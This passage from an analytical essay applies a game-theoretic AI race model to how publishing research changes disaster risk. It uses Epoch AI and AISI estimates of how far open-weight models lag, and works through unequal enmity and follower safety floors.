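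Other pairs of competitors are further apart. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

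That four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

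These differences have a large effect in the race model. If the leader's closest rival were an open-weight developer, enmity were 0.8 and full precautions took six months, a four-month lead would mean a 17 percent risk of disaster (with h = 1). A lead of six or seven months would mean no risk.

The lag also varies with the ability being tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the best open models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks, but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, found that GLM-5.2 matched a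 February 2026 model on hacking, but only a December 2025 model overall. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag of a newer model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

### Why a test score is not a lead

These gaps don't measure the lead (Δ) in the race model, because tests are run on finished AI systems, after each developer has given up some capability for safety. In the 2016 model, the leader gives up its lead for safety, so the two scores end up almost equal unless the lead is very wide.

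With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.125 and the follower's is 0.025. With a lead of 0.7, the levels rise to 0.875 and 0.175. The developers are practically tied on performance in both races, but the risk of disaster is 87.5 percent with the smaller lead and 12.5 percent with the larger one. Close results on public tests may therefore mean that the leader has almost no lead, or that it has a large one and is using it to be safer.

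Tests also probably understate the gap between closed and open models. Epoch AI notes that closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, so tests can miss them, and that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. A lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The follower may need less time than the lag if it has just bought a large number of chips.

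The delay from full precautions is even harder to estimate. OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 is a poor guide, because full precautions in the model have to remove all the risk. The common rule in Gan's illustrative scenario adds 51 months to the last stage of development and still leaves some risk.

A two-month lead would equal more than 4 units if full precautions took two weeks, but only about 0.04 units if they took 51 months. The paper that saves the follower a week would add nothing to the risk in the first case. In the second, it would add about 0.6 percentage points if h is 1, and less than 0.1 if h is 0.2. Publication is a serious problem in this model only if the true delay from full precautions is between these two values and within a few multiples of the lead.

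### Followers that are less hostile

So far, every developer has had the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but don't work it out. When enmity is unequal, the e in Δ/e is the follower's, because only the follower's enmity affects the leader's safety.

Suppose again that the lead is two months and full precautions take six months, with h back at 1. A week's help to the follower adds 4.8 percentage points to a risk of 58 percent if the follower's enmity is 0.8, and 9.6 points to a risk of 17 percent if it is 0.4. If it is 0.2, the leader takes full precautions with some lead to spare, so the week's help does not raise the risk.

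A scientist who helps only friendly developers could therefore add more risk than one who gives the same help to a hostile developer. The total risk would still be lower in the race with the friendly follower, but the scientist usually can't choose which race to be in.

When enmity is unequal, the rival that limits the leader's safety may not be the developer in second place. The leader has to discourage every rival, and each gives up only if the leader's safety is no higher than that rival's distance behind divided by its enmity, so the limit is set by the rival with the smallest ratio.

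Suppose full precautions take six months. The second developer is two months behind the leader with an enmity of 0.4, and the third is three months behind with an enmity of 0.9. The second would overtake if the leader's safety level were above 0.83, and the third would overtake if it were above 0.56. The leader therefore chooses 0.56, and the risk is 44 percent. A paper that saves the third developer a week adds 4.3 percentage points to the risk. A paper that saves the second developer a week adds nothing, because the second would have to gain almost three weeks before the risk changed.

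The earlier result that a third developer's weight is zero until it passes the follower therefore holds only if the third is not much more hostile than the follower. But a rival's hostility doesn't matter if it is further behind than the delay from full precautions, because it can't overtake the leader even by dropping all precautions. With a six-month delay, an open-weight developer seven months behind would not influence the leader, while one four months behind might.

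Enmity matters much less if h is small. If h is 0.2 and the lead is 0.33, a follower's enmity affects the leader's safety only if that enmity is below about 0.08. Reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 would halve how much the follower minds losing but would not change the leader's precautions.

### Followers with a minimum level of safety

Developers may also differ in how far they are willing to go. Suppose the follower never lets its safety fall below a floor, f, because of its principles, its engineers or the law. It then can't overtake a leader whose safety is Δ + f or less. With h = 1, the leader's safety becomes the larger of

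Δ/e and Δ + f, up to a maximum of 1.

The floor works even though the follower never builds its AI, because a leader that knows the lowest level of safety its rival will accept has less to guard against and can take more precautions itself.

This seems to support a simple rule for publishing, which is to worry less about helping more careful developers. One version of the rule multiplies the expected harm by the follower's carelessness, 1 − f. The table compares this version with the model for a two-month lead, full precautions that take six months, and an enmity of 0.8.

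| Follower's floor | Risk before the paper | Added by a week's help | Added according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 0.25 | 42% | 3.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.5 | 17% | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0 points | 1.0 point |

The rule gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. A higher floor greatly lowers the risk, but it hardly changes the harm from helping a follower gain a week until the floor and the lead add up to 1. Beyond that point, the leader has lead to spare, so the help does no harm. A follower with a floor of 0.8 could gain more than three weeks before the leader gave up any precautions, whereas even a day's gain by a follower with a floor of 0.5 would make the leader give up some.

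The recipient's caution is therefore not enough to judge how harmful a publication is. Helping a follower with a floor of 0.7 does almost no harm when it is two months behind, but when it is one month behind, helping it does as much harm as helping a follower with a floor of 0.5. The leader also has to believe in the floor. A voluntary policy that a company can rewrite when a rival gets close, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, may not reassure anyone.

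A legal minimum would be more convincing, and it could lead a developer to take more precautions than the law requires. If everyone had to take two-thirds of full precautions, a leader with a two-month lead could take all of them. If the developers were level, neither would go above the minimum, but the risk would be limited to 33 percent instead of 100 percent.

A floor and a low value of h both limit how dangerous the winner can be, but they affect the race differently. Roussel and colleagues limit the risk from racing to 15 percent by fixing a racing state's safety at 0.85. Such a state gains only 0.15 units of speed, less than a month if full precautions take six. A leader two months ahead could ignore that gain, and there would be no risk. If h is 0.15 instead, a developer that drops its precautions gains the full six months. With an enmity of 0.8, the same leader would then have a safety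 level of 0.33, and the risk would be 10 percent. Predicting the effect of a publication therefore requires knowing both how much time a developer could save by being careless and how dangerous that would be.

With floors, helping a careful follower take the lead can also increase the risk. Suppose the follower has a safety floor of 0.8 and its rival, the current leader, has none. When they draw level, the rival wins with a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent. If the careful developer then moves a month ahead, it still won't go below 0.8, so the rival can win by cutting its own safety to 0.63, which raises the risk to 37 percent.

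Further help to the careful developer raises the risk, because the rival has to cut safety more to keep winning. The rival gives up only when the careful developer is almost four months ahead, by which time the risk has passed 80 percent. The careful developer then wins, and the risk drops to 20 percent. If the rival had a floor of 0.5, it could no longer win once the careful developer was only 1.8 months ahead.
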